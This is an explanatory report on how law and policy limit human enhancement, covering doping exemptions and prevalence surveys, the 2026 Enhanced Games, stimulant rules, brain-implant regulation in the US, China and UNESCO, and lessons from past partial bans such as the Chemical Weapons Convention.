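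A therapeutic use exemption lets an athlete with a medical need use a banned substance or method. A committee of doctors decides, and the athlete has to satisfy four conditions. The first two appear in a policy of the International Soft Tennis Federation, ISTF (2024), which follows WADA's standard:

- The athlete has a clearly diagnosed condition that requires the banned treatment.
- The treatment will probably not improve performance significantly beyond the athlete's normal state of health.
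- The treatment is a recognised one for the condition, and no reasonable permitted alternative exists.
- The need does not result from the athlete's own earlier doping.

The second condition is close to Boorse's idea, but it compares athletes with their own healthy selves instead of with the average person, so a champion who falls ill may return to a champion's level.

WADA's new rules, the *2027 International Standard for Therapeutic Use Exemptions*, take effect in January 2027. The first draft dropped the requirement to consider permitted alternatives, but WADA restored it in the second draft after sports bodies and others objected.

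WADA's medical guidance is strict about diagnoses that could easily be applied too broadly. A man can get an exemption for testosterone if his testicles or pituitary gland have been damaged, but not if his level is low because of age, stress or overtraining, even though his symptoms may be similar. WADA's medical staff analysed the Olympic Games from 2010 to 2018 and found that fewer than 1% of competitors had a medical exemption, and that those who did were not significantly more likely to win a medal.

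American baseball, which has its own rules, had a different experience after it began testing for amphetamines in 2006. It gave 28 players exemptions for ADHD that year and 103 in 2007, and the number stayed near or above 100 for roughly a decade. Some of these players had presumably taken the drugs legitimately before they needed permission. But the exemptions rose almost fourfold in a year, to about 8% of players, which is twice the rate of ADHD among American adults (around 4%). Doctors can use a blood test to support a diagnosis of hormone deficiency, but they diagnose ADHD largely from what the patient and the family tell them.

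WADA has forbidden gene doping since 2003, before anyone was known to have tried it. The ban covers editing, silencing or transferring genes if this could improve performance. It also covers the use of normal or modified cells, and in 2026 WADA added parts of cells. The Biathlon Integrity Unit's *The 2026 Prohibited List* says this rules out transplants of mitochondria.

No athlete is known to have been sanctioned for gene doping, though some may have done it without being caught. Laboratories can look for an added gene, because the artificial versions usually lack stretches of DNA that the natural gene contains. An edit that changes only a few letters of DNA doesn't leave these gaps. Some athletes are also born with useful mutations. The Finnish skier Eero Mäntyranta, who won Olympic gold medals in the 1960s, inherited one that gave him far more red blood cells than normal. Sports bodies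 allow that advantage but ban athletes from getting a similar one with erythropoietin (EPO), a hormone that makes the body produce red blood cells. Defenders of this distinction usually argue that sport exists to display natural talent developed by effort. Critics answer that rewarding lucky genes is no fairer than rewarding drugs.

### How much doping the tests miss

Laboratories found a banned substance in 0.80% of the 288,865 samples they analysed in 2023, according to AthleticsAfrica's *WADA publishes 2023 Testing Figures Report*. That percentage is a poor guide to how many athletes dope, because a test detects a drug for only a limited time after use and some positive results come from athletes with exemptions. Researchers have therefore asked athletes about doping, using methods that hide each person's answer.

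*Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys* (Ulrich, Pope and colleagues, 2018) reports the most cited survey, which covered 2,167 athletes at two events in 2011, the World Championships in Athletics in Daegu, South Korea, and the Pan-Arab Games in Doha, Qatar. Each athlete thought of someone whose birthday they knew. If the birthday fell between the 1st and the 10th of a month, the athlete answered a harmless question about whether that person was born in the first half of the year. Otherwise, the athlete answered whether they had knowingly used a banned substance or method in the past 12 months. The researchers saw only a "yes" or a "no" and could not know which question the athlete had answered.

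They could still estimate the overall rate of doping. About one athlete in three gets the harmless question, and about half of those answer yes. Suppose 457 of 1,000 athletes say yes. About 333 of the 1,000 answered the harmless question, which accounts for about 167 of the yeses. The other 290 must come from the 667 who answered the doping question, so about 43.5% of that group admitted doping, which is close to the result in Daegu.

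The same athletes in Daegu and a separate group in Doha also completed a second survey. They read five statements, four about birthdays and one about doping, and reported only how many were true. *Hidden figures* (Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues, 2022) reports much lower estimates of doping from this survey. The table also includes the rates of positive tests from *Erythropoiesis-Targeted Doping in Sports*.

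| | Positive tests | First survey | Second survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doping, Daegu | 0.5% | 43.6% | 21.2% |
| Doping, Doha | 3.6% | 57.1% | 10.6% |
| Use of ordinary supplements, Doha | not tested | 70.1% | 8.6% |

The last row is a check on the methods, since athletes have little reason to hide taking vitamins. *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes* (Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues, 2023), by the researchers behind the first survey, points out that other studies find about 70% of elite athletes using supplements, so the second survey seems to have missed most of them. The researchers suspect that athletes lost count of the true statements. Each of the four birthday statements had a one in two chance of being true, so the average answer should have been two even if nobody doped. In Daegu it was only 1.8, with the doping statement included. To correct for this, Petróczi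 and colleagues assumed that about a third of the athletes had deliberately given low answers. With a different assumption, Ulrich and colleagues got doping rates of at least 37% for Daegu and 40% for Doha from the same data.

Petróczi and colleagues fairly reply that most other surveys of this kind in elite sport produced estimates between 0% and 25%. In one later study that used both methods, the two gave similar estimates for the use of hormone-boosting supplements but very different ones for doping (55.4% and 12.8%). Athletes who answered at random could also have pushed the first survey's estimate towards 50%. But this alone is unlikely to explain the gap, because more than three quarters of the athletes in Daegu would have had to answer at random to turn a true rate of 21.2% into an estimate of 43.6%.

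Wider evidence suggests 2011 was not typical of sport as a whole. In *Doping Prevalence in Sport from Indirect Estimation Models*, Sagoe, Cruyff and colleagues (2026) combined 34 studies with about 46,000 participants. They estimated that 14.1% of competitive athletes in studies covering several sports had doped in the past year, and 22.6% at some time. The studies were mostly European, and where researchers checked, an average of 29% of participants had not followed the instructions. When asked directly for *Doping Prevalence among U.S. Elite Athletes Subject to Drug Testing*, between 6.5% and 9.2% of elite American athletes reported using something on the list in the past year without an exemption.

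Tests therefore catch only a small fraction of dopers, but the ban may still reduce how much dopers take, because they have to use smaller doses to stay below the detection limit. The women's shot put record dates from 1987, when East Germany and other states ran steroid programmes and sports bodies did not yet regularly test athletes out of season. Throwers have rarely come within a metre of it since the early 1990s.

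Savulescu and two colleagues proposed in 2004 that sports bodies permit safe drugs and test athletes' health instead. Professional cycling had already tried something similar. From 1997, when there was no reliable test for EPO, officials stopped any man from racing if red cells made up more than 50% of his blood, a level that makes clots more likely. The limit probably prevented the most dangerous doses, but riders also knew from it how far they could go, and many used EPO to get just below 50%.

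### The Enhanced Games

Supporters of open doping got their own event, the Enhanced Games, in Las Vegas on 24 May 2026. The Games offered $250,000 for winning an event and $1 million for beating a world record. Organisers said 38 of the 42 competitors had taken banned drugs under medical supervision. SwimSwam's *Enhanced Games Releases PED Usage Data Ahead of Inaugural Competition* gives the organisers' figures: 91% of athletes used testosterone, 79% growth hormone, 62% stimulants and 41% EPO. The organisers did not publish what each athlete took.

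Organisers had predicted several world records, but only one athlete beat one. The Greek swimmer Kristian Gkolomeev swam the 50 metres freestyle in 20.81 seconds, 0.07 seconds faster than the official record. He wore a type of suit that the Olympics ban (Muller, 2026, *Enhanced Games*), so nobody can tell how much of the difference came from the drugs. Bangor University's *The Enhanced Games set out to transform sport* (2026) notes that he had already claimed a record at a pilot event in 2025.

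Three winners at the 2026 Enhanced Games, the sprinters Fred Kerley and Tristan Evelyn and the swimmer Hunter Armstrong, said they had taken no drugs. The organisers counted only four competitors who had taken none. All three winners beat weak fields, and none was at their best. Kerley won the 100 metres in 9.97 seconds, against a personal best of 9.76. Mata (2026), in *Enhanced Games 2026*, pointed out that this time would have put him last in the 2024 Olympic final, and that Evelyn's would not have got her out of the heats at the 2025 World Championships.

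The better evidence for the drugs comes from comparing athletes with their younger selves. According to Reason's *The Enhanced Games Proved Enhancement Works But Youth Works Better* (2026), 13 athletes set 21 personal bests, an average of 6.4 years after their previous ones. That is unusual for people in their thirties. However, there was no comparison group, at least one of the 13 had taken no drugs, and all had excellent coaches, months of paid training and the chance of a large prize. The University of Birmingham commentary *Harm Reduction in the Enhanced Games* had already compared the project to a poorly designed drug trial in 2025.

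The athletes took the drugs for only eight or nine weeks, instead of the 20 the organisers had planned, so the Games provide little evidence of what a longer course could do. In 1996, Shalender Bhasin and colleagues had already shown that testosterone builds muscle, in an experiment that gave 43 healthy men either a large weekly dose or a placebo for ten weeks. Men who took the hormone without training gained about 3 kg of lean mass, more than men who trained on placebo, and men who both took it and trained gained about 6 kg. But strength helps a sprinter less than a weightlifter, and elite athletes have already made most of the easy gains.

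Nobody yet knows whether the competitors will suffer lasting harm. Steroids and EPO can damage the heart and blood vessels over years, so two months of supervised use followed by one race reveals little about the long-term risk. Max Martin, the company's chief executive, argues that openness is safer because athletes who have to hide their doping take untested drugs, then other drugs to mask them. In an interview in Russell (2026), *The Company Behind the 'Steroid Olympics' Wants To Make Enhanced Pro Athletes Mainstream*, he said that 43% of Olympians admit to using banned substances. That figure is the higher of the two estimates for the 2011 athletics championships, not a count of Olympians, but his argument about concealment doesn't depend on it.

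The Games also advertise a business. According to Russell, the company hopes that its online medical service, which prescribes products such as testosterone to the public, will grow larger than its sports business. Investors valued the company at $1.2 billion when it listed its shares in May 2026. The shares closed at $9.70 on the first day and had fallen to $5.36 soon after the Games, according to Front Office Sports' *Clean Athletes Stole the Show at the Enhanced Games* (2026).

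Organisers defended the drugs by saying that the FDA had approved all of them. But the FDA approves drugs for particular uses, and improving athletic performance is not one of them. This matters little for testosterone, which American doctors may prescribe off-label, but the growth hormone statute does not allow off-label prescribing.

### Stimulants and modafinil

Ordinary medicine has no equivalent of a doping test. In the United States, amphetamine (sold as Adderall) and methylphenidate (Ritalin) are in Schedule II, the strictest class of drugs that doctors can prescribe. The government limits how much manufacturers may produce, and patients need a new prescription each time. Modafinil, which keeps people awake, is in the less strict Schedule IV. Britain controls amphetamine and methylphenidate similarly. It requires a prescription for modafinil, but possessing the drug without one is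 not a crime.

All these controls depend on the doctor's diagnosis and on the patient keeping the pills. Studies have found that students who read about ADHD can imitate it well enough to pass the common questionnaires. Once the patient leaves the pharmacy, nobody checks who takes the drug. In American national surveys from 2015 and 2016, about 2% of adults had misused a prescription stimulant in the past year. More than half of them said they did it to stay alert or concentrate, and more than half had most recently got the pills free from friends or relatives.

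Use is more common in some groups. A 2015 review estimated that 17% of American college students had misused stimulants at some time. *A Comparison of the Cheater Detection and the Unrelated Question Models* reports an indirect survey of about 3,000 triathletes, in which 15.1% had used illicit or prescription drugs in the past year to improve attention, memory or similar abilities. That was slightly more than the 13.0% who had used drugs for physical performance. In the Global Drug Survey, an online questionnaire, the share of participants who had taken drugs for mental performance rose from 5% in 2015 to 14% in 2017. Because participants volunteer and many are drug users, the rise is more informative than the percentages themselves.

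The benefits are small for most healthy people. In 2020 Carl Roberts and colleagues combined the results of placebo-controlled trials in healthy adults who were not short of sleep. Methylphenidate improved performance by 0.21 standard deviations on average, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. It helped most with recall and sustained attention. Modafinil improved performance by 0.12 standard deviations on average, and amphetamine had no clear effect.

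Results are less encouraging on harder tasks. Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues (2023) gave 40 healthy people methylphenidate, amphetamine, modafinil or a placebo on different days and asked them to fill an imaginary rucksack with the most valuable items it could carry. On the drugs, people spent longer and made more moves, but their choices were less systematic and their solutions no better. Those who did well on the placebo tended to fall below average on a drug. In an earlier trial of 46 young adults, amphetamine made hardly any difference to test scores, but people believed they had done better.

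The drugs clearly help in some circumstances. Modafinil restores much of the alertness that people lose after a night without sleep, and the US Air Force has authorised both modafinil and amphetamine for pilots on long missions. The FDA treats shift work disorder as a medical condition and has approved modafinil for it. A healthy nurse can develop the disorder by working nights, and may then lawfully take a drug that a student may not take to study.

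The drugs' weak effects probably limit non-medical use more than the prescription rules do. The rules do stop companies from selling stimulants openly as study aids. In 2008 Cephalon, the maker of modafinil, agreed to pay $425 million over its promotion of three drugs, including claims that modafinil helped with general tiredness. But the rules have not been tested against the demand that a drug with a large, obvious effect on intelligence would create.

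### When a vague line makes a usable rule

A law can be workable even if it rests on a boundary that is vague in theory. No exact height makes a child short, and no exact number of drinks makes a driver dangerous, but officials can choose a limit and measure people against it, as the FDA does with height. The FDA's limit is unfair to some children close to it. An exact definition of disease would not remove that unfairness, because Billy's disadvantage did not come from a disease.

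A rule is harder to apply when it depends on a person's motive or on symptoms that nobody else can observe. Anti-doping officials avoid most of this problem by banning the substance for every competitor and requiring the few who are ill to prove it to doctors they did not choose. Prescription law requires less proof, since patients choose their doctors and the doctors often have no physical test to rely on. The pills are also easy to share. Both systems miss most violations, but a sports body can test athletes at any time and end their careers over the results, while few people would accept random blood tests for students or office workers.

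Cognitive enhancement would therefore be easier to restrict if it had to be done in a specialist clinic and a committee had to approve each patient, as Britain requires for mitochondrial donation. Gene therapy and implants fit that description, at least for now, but pills do not.

Even then, the law would depend on what doctors accept as a disease. Doctors judge a child's height against that of other children the same age. They diagnose osteoporosis, or fragile bones, when an older woman's bone density is at least 2.5 standard deviations below the average for young adults, so many women qualify by growing old. Today they mostly judge a patient's memory against that of people the same age. If a safe memory treatment appeared and doctors began to compare patients with 25-year-olds instead, a large share of healthy pensioners would have a treatable disorder. The law would then permit what it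 had previously banned as enhancement, even though no legislature had voted to change it.

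## What limits exist on brain implants?

Almost no laws forbid surgeons from implanting a brain-computer interface in a healthy person. In practice, healthy people cannot get one, because regulators allow these implants only for patients, and none was on sale anywhere until March 2026.

### What the implants can do

Most of these implants read signals from the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. Neurons there still fire when a paralysed person tries to move a hand or say a word, even though the signals never reach the muscles.

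Casey Harrell, an American with ALS, can no longer speak clearly because the disease kills the nerve cells that control movement. His implant picks words from a vocabulary of 125,000 and reads them aloud in a copy of his old voice. According to NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak* (2026), he used it at home for more than 3,800 hours over almost 23 months. He rated 79% of about 180,000 sentences as correct or mostly correct.

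Other implants restore other abilities. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) describes a device that lets its users type by attempting finger movements. NEO, the Chinese implant now on sale, controls a robotic glove that closes the wearer's hand. Isaacs-Thomas (2026), in *ICYMI*, explains that NEO users must be 18 to 60 years old and partly paralysed by a neck injury, with some movement left in their upper arms.

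Few people have any of these devices. In November 2026, about 120 people in China had had an implant for more than a month, according to 科技区角's *中国脑机接口植入患者人数已达120人* (2026), and doctors had written 12 commercial prescriptions for NEO. Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (2026) reported that Neuralink had worked with more than 30 participants by then. A 2025 review, *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*, found 80 people in studies worldwide. These counts overlap and leave some people out, but together they suggest a total somewhat above 200.

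### How far this is from higher intelligence

None of these devices makes a healthy person more intelligent. They replace a way of communicating that healthy people already have, and they do it less well, so the brain surgery would not help someone who can already speak and type. In 2023 two Californian teams decoded attempted speech at 62 and 78 words a minute, then records, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation.

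The companies' ambitions go much further. In *The Merge*, Vance profiles Noland Arbaugh, who received Neuralink's first implant in January 2024, and writes of AI "fused right into his brain". Arbaugh's implant lets him move a cursor, so he can browse the web, play chess and use a chatbot, but the chatbot helps him no more than it helps anyone with a mouse.

To improve thinking directly, an implant would probably have to change brain activity as well as read it. Researchers can already produce sensations of touch by stimulating the brain. Xing, Zhang and Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, describe five people who received this stimulation over periods of 2 to 10 years. But a sensation of touch is much simpler than a fact or a skill, and nobody knows how to give someone those by stimulating the brain.

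Memory research has come closest to enhancement. In 2018 Youssef Ezzyat and colleagues tested 25 epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. When software detected activity that usually preceded forgetting a word, it triggered a brief electrical pulse, which raised the chance that the patient would later recall the word by about 15%. The same year, Robert Hampson and colleagues reported a gain of more than a third on a picture-memory task in eight patients. These effects are real, but the patients had epilepsy, which often damages memory, and the tests measured recall of words and pictures, not reasoning. Neither study shows that a healthy person would gain a lasting benefit.

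### Device approval as an unstated ban

Regulators approve a medical device for an intended use. In the United States, a company needs the FDA's permission to test an implant on people, and must then show in a larger study, called a pivotal trial, that the device is safe and effective for a particular group of patients. Neuralink announced in November 2026 that the FDA had cleared it to begin a pivotal trial in people with ALS. If the trial succeeds, the company can apply to sell the implant for that use. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Securing U.S. Leadership in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) estimates that the review alone takes 12 to 18 months.

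The FDA has to weigh the benefit to the intended users against the risk. The best long-term safety data come from BrainGate, an American research programme that followed 14 people for a total of 12,203 days between 2004 and 2021. Xing and colleagues report 68 device-related problems, or about two per person per year. Six were serious, or one for every five or six years of use. Half of the 68 were skin irritation, mainly around a connector that passed through the scalp, which wireless implants do not need. No one had a deep infection that required removing the device.

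A person who cannot speak may reasonably accept those risks. A healthy person has no proven benefit to weigh against them, so the FDA would have no basis for approving the same implant as an enhancement. This works like a selective ban, although no legislature has voted for one. The restriction depends entirely on the evidence. American law counts a product as a device if it is meant to affect "any function of the body", which includes improving a normal function. An implant that was safe and clearly improved memory could therefore win approval for healthy people.

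The FDA has already separated treatment from enhancement for one device, the silicone gel breast implant. In 1992 it restricted these implants because their makers had not shown that they were safe. Women who needed reconstruction after cancer surgery could still get them by joining a study, but hardly anyone could get them for cosmetic enlargement. In 2006, satisfied by years of safety data, the agency approved them for both purposes, with a minimum age of 22 for enlargement.

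Approval for patients can also provide a way round the restriction. Once a device is on the market, American doctors may use it off-label, meaning for a purpose the FDA has not approved. The FDA approved deep brain stimulators, which send pulses through implanted electrodes, for tremor in 1997, and some doctors have since used them off-label for Tourette's syndrome. However, the statute protects a doctor's freedom to use a device for "any condition or disease", and a healthy person's wish for a better memory is neither. It is uncertain whether a surgeon could legally implant a device for that reason, and the surgeon could be sued if anything went wrong. The surgeon would probably also need the manufacturer's help, because a brain-computer interface is useless without its software, and the manufacturer is not allowed to promote an unapproved use.

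Since December 2022, the FDA has had the power to ban one use of a medical device and leave the others legal. Congress gave it this power after a court overturned the agency's 2020 ban on using electric shock machines to stop people with disabilities from hurting themselves or others. The court held in 2021 that the FDA could ban a device completely but not for one purpose, since that would interfere with the practice of medicine. The agency could now forbid a brain implant for enhancement and leave it available to paralysed patients, but only if it found substantial deception or an unreasonable and substantial risk of illness or injury. It could not ban the use just because it was unfair to people without implants.

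China's system also ties approval to a medical use. It puts the NEO implant in Class III, its highest-risk category, which requires clinical trials and continued safety monitoring. Separate rules for new medical technologies that took effect in May 2026 let hospitals begin early research without prior government approval. But Conventus Law's *China Clears World’s First Invasive Brain-Computer Interface For Commercial Use* explains that a company cannot use those rules to avoid device approval for a finished implant.

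### UNESCO's Recommendation

In November 2025 the member states of UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology. It covers implants, wearable headsets and the data from both. UN News (2025) describes it as non-binding guidance that countries can base their own policies on.

Its provisions on enhancement go further than most national laws. According to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics*, a summary by lawyers at the firm Covington, they call on states to:

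- prohibit any direct or indirect pressure on people to use neurotechnology for enhancement
- prohibit enhancement that undermines human dignity, identity or equal opportunity
- issue guidance on which enhancements are acceptable, which are off limits, and which need strict conditions and oversight.

The third point leaves the hardest decisions to each government. The Recommendation requires three categories but does not assign devices to them, so one country could allow a memory implant that its neighbour forbids, and both could claim to comply.

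The second point could be read narrowly or very broadly. An expensive implant that helped its owner pass exams would reduce other people's opportunities, at least until they could afford one. Private tutoring does the same, and hardly any country bans it. A strict reading of "equal opportunity" would rule out almost any effective, expensive enhancement. A government could also address the concern by paying for the implants, and the Recommendation elsewhere asks for fair access to neurotechnology.

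Indirect pressure is just as difficult to define. An employer who promotes only staff with implants is clearly applying it. But if many people in a profession chose implants and worked faster, the others would feel pressure to follow even if nobody asked them to. A state can punish the employer, but it could remove the pressure in the second case only by restricting the implants themselves, because there would be no one to punish.

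The limits for children are clearer. A guide by three of UNESCO's national commissions explains that states should allow neurotechnology for children for medical purposes and for other well-justified, scientifically proven uses, such as helping pupils with learning difficulties. They should not allow it to optimise the performance of healthy children with full cognitive function. This line between treatment and enhancement will depend on diagnosis, as do the rules on stimulants. For adults at work, the guide describes a consent requirement under which workers must opt in individually and be able to opt out at any time.

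The Recommendation may still influence binding law. Inside Privacy notes that UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on AI partly inspired the European Union's AI Act.

### National rules on coercion, data and augmentation

Most national rules address forced use or data and do not restrict augmentation itself. *Ethics Guidelines for Brain-Computer Interface Research* (2024), issued by China's National Science and Technology Ethics Commission, discusses augmentation more fully than any other official document, but it is not binding. The table sorts the main rules by what they target.

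| Rule | Target | Binding? | Effect on an adult who wants augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microchip laws in several US states | Coercion | Yes | None |
| Neural data laws in four US states | Data | Yes | None |
| Chile's constitution | Data and mental integrity | Yes | Leaves any limits to later laws |
| National Science and Technology Ethics Commission guidelines | Mainly research, including augmentation | No | Calls for moderation |
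| EU rules on non-medical brain stimulators | Augmentation devices | Yes | The device must meet strict safety rules |

In 2006, after companies began selling identification chips that fit under the skin, Wisconsin passed the first American law against requiring anyone to have a microchip implanted. Violators face a penalty of up to $10,000 a day. California and several other states followed. Wisconsin's law does not define a microchip, so it might cover a brain implant, but California's covers only devices that can transmit personal information.

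These laws do not forbid employers from offering chips. In 2017 Three Square Market, a Wisconsin company, offered its staff a chip implanted in the hand for opening doors and buying snacks, and about 50 accepted. The offer was legal because employees could refuse. The UNESCO provision on indirect pressure would at least make it relevant how free employees feel to refuse their employer.

In 2026 Vermont's House of Representatives passed a bill that deals directly with brain technology. *An act relating to neurological rights and the use of artificial intelligence* (Vermont General Assembly, 2026) would recognise a right to protection from "unauthorized" alterations to mental functions critical to personality, so adults could still authorise changes to themselves. The House's version set no penalties for violating neurological rights and asked an advisory council to propose definitions by January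 2027.

Colorado became the first state to protect neural data by law in April 2024, and California followed that September. Montana and Connecticut did the same in 2025. All four states added data from the nervous system to existing privacy laws, but they define that data differently. California's law covers measurements of the brain and of nerves in the rest of the body, while Connecticut's covers only the central nervous system. UNESCO's Recommendation is broader than either, since it also covers eye movements and heart rate when a company uses them to infer a person's mental state.

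A 2021 amendment to Chile's constitution requires scientific and technological development to respect people's physical and mental integrity, and requires legislators to protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the amendment, later bought a headset from the American company Emotiv that records brain signals through the scalp. He complained that the company kept his recordings and that he could not access them without paying. In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete his data and told the authorities to check whether the headset met Chilean rules.

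The court case concerned a product that any healthy adult could buy. The judges objected to the handling of the data and the lack of official review, not to the headset's purpose, so a company that obtained proper consent and stored recordings safely could still offer augmentation. The words "mental integrity" could support a stricter ruling, for example against an implant that altered a user's personality, but no Chilean court has had to decide such a case.

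**Augmentation.** The Chinese guidelines ask researchers to focus on restoring lost functions. They allow work on augmentation, such as improving attention or memory, only "to a certain extent", under strict regulation and with a clear benefit. They also call for strict control of the technology in education, employment and other competitive areas, and for stricter ethical review of studies involving children's brain development.

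The guidelines define augmentation as the use of non-invasive devices, so an implant for a healthy person has no category of its own. They do not forbid such an implant, but they require sufficient evidence of safety and benefit for invasive research, and nobody has that evidence for healthy people. They also advise researchers to avoid using augmentation to replace or weaken human decision-making until it has been proven to surpass human ability and society has agreed to it, a restriction that would be unusual in a Western text. This amounts to a moratorium until both conditions are met, but the commission does not say who would decide whether they have been.

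Chinese practice may be less restrained. In 2024, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, analysed Chinese publications on the subject. Its *Key Takeaways for “Bibliometric Analysis of China’s Non-Therapeutic Brain-Computer Interface Research”* reports that many concern disease, but that researchers and their funders also see cognitive augmentation as a primary goal.

The European Union's medical device law covers equipment that stimulates the brain through the skull with electric currents or magnetic fields, even when the maker claims no medical purpose. In 2022 the European Commission moved such products into the highest risk class. A company can sell healthy people a brain-stimulation headset to improve concentration if the headset meets strict safety requirements.

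### Competition with China

American and Chinese officials both want their countries to lead in brain implants, which makes new restrictions harder to pass. In July 2025 seven Chinese ministries published a plan for the industry. Its goal, according to CSET's translation, *Implementation Opinions of Seven Ministries on Promoting the Innovative Development*, is to create two or three globally influential companies by 2030. The government also acted quickly on the NEO implant, which had a medical insurance code within 48 hours of its approval, according to Conventus Law.

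The American response has been to ask for faster approval. In September 2026, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, a congressional advisory body, published a staff paper warning that China is emerging as the new leader. The paper, which does not necessarily represent the commission's official position, argues that the leading country will have an advantage in health, the economy and national security. Its military example is a soldier who controls a swarm of drones by thought. It proposes that Congress require a single ethics review for each trial run at several hospitals, make the FDA slower to halt early trials, and have the agency explain its rejections of applications more clearly.

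The paper proposes no limits on enhancement. It treats privacy law partly as a handicap, saying that China has no rules specific to neural data "to slow them down". China has no binding rules of this kind, but the Chinese ethics guidelines do discuss neural data and require researchers to follow China's general law on personal information.

The race may also be closer than the commission's staff suggest. Paradromics' *China's Recent Developments and What They Mean for the U.S* calls the situation "more nuanced" than headlines about China pulling ahead. NEO's electrodes rest on the membrane around the brain and control a glove, while several American devices have electrodes inside the brain and can decode speech. Paradromics, a Texas company, has an interest in this comparison because it makes an implant with electrodes inside the brain. In September, Paradromics (2026) announced that its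 first user had spoken with her grandchildren by phone, and said its technology was designed to "restore and enhance human capabilities".

So far the two countries are competing mainly over treatments, and most of the commission's proposals would help paralysed people get a useful device sooner. But they would also weaken the main barrier to enhancement, the slow and demanding approval process. If Congress speeds up that process without addressing healthy users, American surgeons will have approved implants before any law sets out what else they may use them for.

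Military research already includes healthy people. In 2019 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded six teams to develop brain-computer interfaces for able-bodied service members. It asked for devices that need no surgery, because the risks of surgery were hard to justify for a healthy soldier. That reason would weaken if surgery became safer, and American commanders might accept more risk if they believed China was already giving its soldiers implants.

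## When do partial bans hold?

The strictness of a rule is a poor guide to how well it will hold. Many athletes dope despite sports bodies' strict rules against it. Hardly any healthy people have brain implants, even though almost no law forbids this.

Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, a book chapter from 2024, reviewed nearly twenty attempts to restrict technologies, from margarine to nuclear weapons. He concluded that bans can work when:

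- the technology needs infrastructure that is large, expensive and visible, or its use is obvious
- few people want it, or none
- a single body makes the decisions and enforces them.

Bans tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in places that are hard to monitor, when they have strong incentives to get it, and when there are many regulators, developers or customers. Sandberg adds that none of the bans was watertight.

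In 2006 Congress restricted online gambling by barring US banks and card companies from processing payments to gambling sites. Most of the money went through these companies, which the government already regulated, so it could enforce the law at a single point without finding the gamblers or closing foreign websites. Some gamblers got round the law, but Sandberg credits it with preventing the growth of a market aimed at Americans.

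The number of parties also matters because each additional one raises the chance that someone misjudges the risk. Suppose 50 laboratories could each carry out a dangerous experiment, and each has a 2% chance of wrongly deciding to go ahead. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does it is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Sandberg calls this problem the unilateralist's curse.

He also argues that bans affect research and commerce more than they affect illegal use. Researchers usually work openly and depend on funding and prestige, and companies avoid legal risk, while criminals are already breaking the law.

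### Valuable technologies that people did not pursue

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for technologies that somebody had a strong reason to pursue but did not pursue. Its paper *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws lessons from three cases.

| Technology | Estimated benefit | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering, such as spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet | $1–10 trillion a year, for $1–10 billion a year | Climate scientists and activists opposed even small experiments |
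| Nuclear power | Up to tens of billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year in some countries | National bans and costly safety rules |
| Challenge trials, which deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine | Covid vaccines more than a month sooner | Medical ethics, enforced by review boards |

In each case, social norms reinforced the formal rules or restrained people where there were none. A drug company that defied the FDA by infecting volunteers would have risked its reputation in medicine, and perhaps its survival, as well as a fine.

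Scientists have the most influence over such norms when a field is young and small, as recombinant DNA research was when biologists halted experiments in 1974. Geoengineering was taboo among climate scientists until the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo in 2006. Within two years, the number of papers on it had grown more than twentyfold. By 2025, a British government agency was funding small outdoor experiments.

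Regulators also have an incentive to be too cautious, because the public blames them if they approve something harmful but rarely if they refuse something useful. An approval system can therefore hold back a technology for decades even if nobody has decided to ban it.

Restricting the use of a technology can also slow its development. Nuclear plants became cheaper with each doubling of capacity until about 1970. Then regulation and public opposition reduced the number of new plants, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply and safely. This effect is probably weaker for heritable editing, because laboratories can improve the technique on embryos that clinics are not allowed to transfer.

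AI Impacts' main doubt is whether anyone was strongly tempted. A cooler climate would benefit nearly everyone, but no company could charge them all for it. People give up a benefit to society more easily than a benefit to themselves, and a couple who want a smarter child, or a company that wants a better AI model, would expect to keep most of the benefit.

### Chemical weapons

In 1899 governments agreed not to use projectiles designed to spread poison gas. As Scharre and Lamberth note in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), the agreement did not cover gas released from canisters. In 1915 the German army opened thousands of cylinders of chlorine near Ypres and let the wind carry the gas to the enemy's trenches.

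The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans a purpose instead of a method of delivery. Under the definition published by the OPCW, which enforces the treaty, every toxic chemical is a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or policing, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Lawyers call this the general-purpose criterion.

Water companies may buy chlorine to disinfect water, for example, but chlorine becomes a chemical weapon if somebody releases it to hurt people. The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* points out that the criterion also covers chemicals that nobody has invented yet.

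Inspectors cannot observe intentions, so the convention also grades known substances in three lists, called schedules:

- **Schedule 1** contains warfare agents such as sarin, and some of the ingredients for the last step in making them. According to OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*, these have little or no permitted use. A country may hold no more than one tonne in total, for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and may transfer them only to other members.
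- **Schedule 2** consists mainly of other ingredients for chemical weapons.
- **Schedule 3** contains chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene. Sites that will make more than 30 tonnes of one in a year must declare it in advance, according to the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025).

The schedules let inspectors check a factory's records against its stocks without having to prove what anyone intended. Chlorine is not on any schedule, so a chlorine attack violates the treaty only under the general-purpose criterion.

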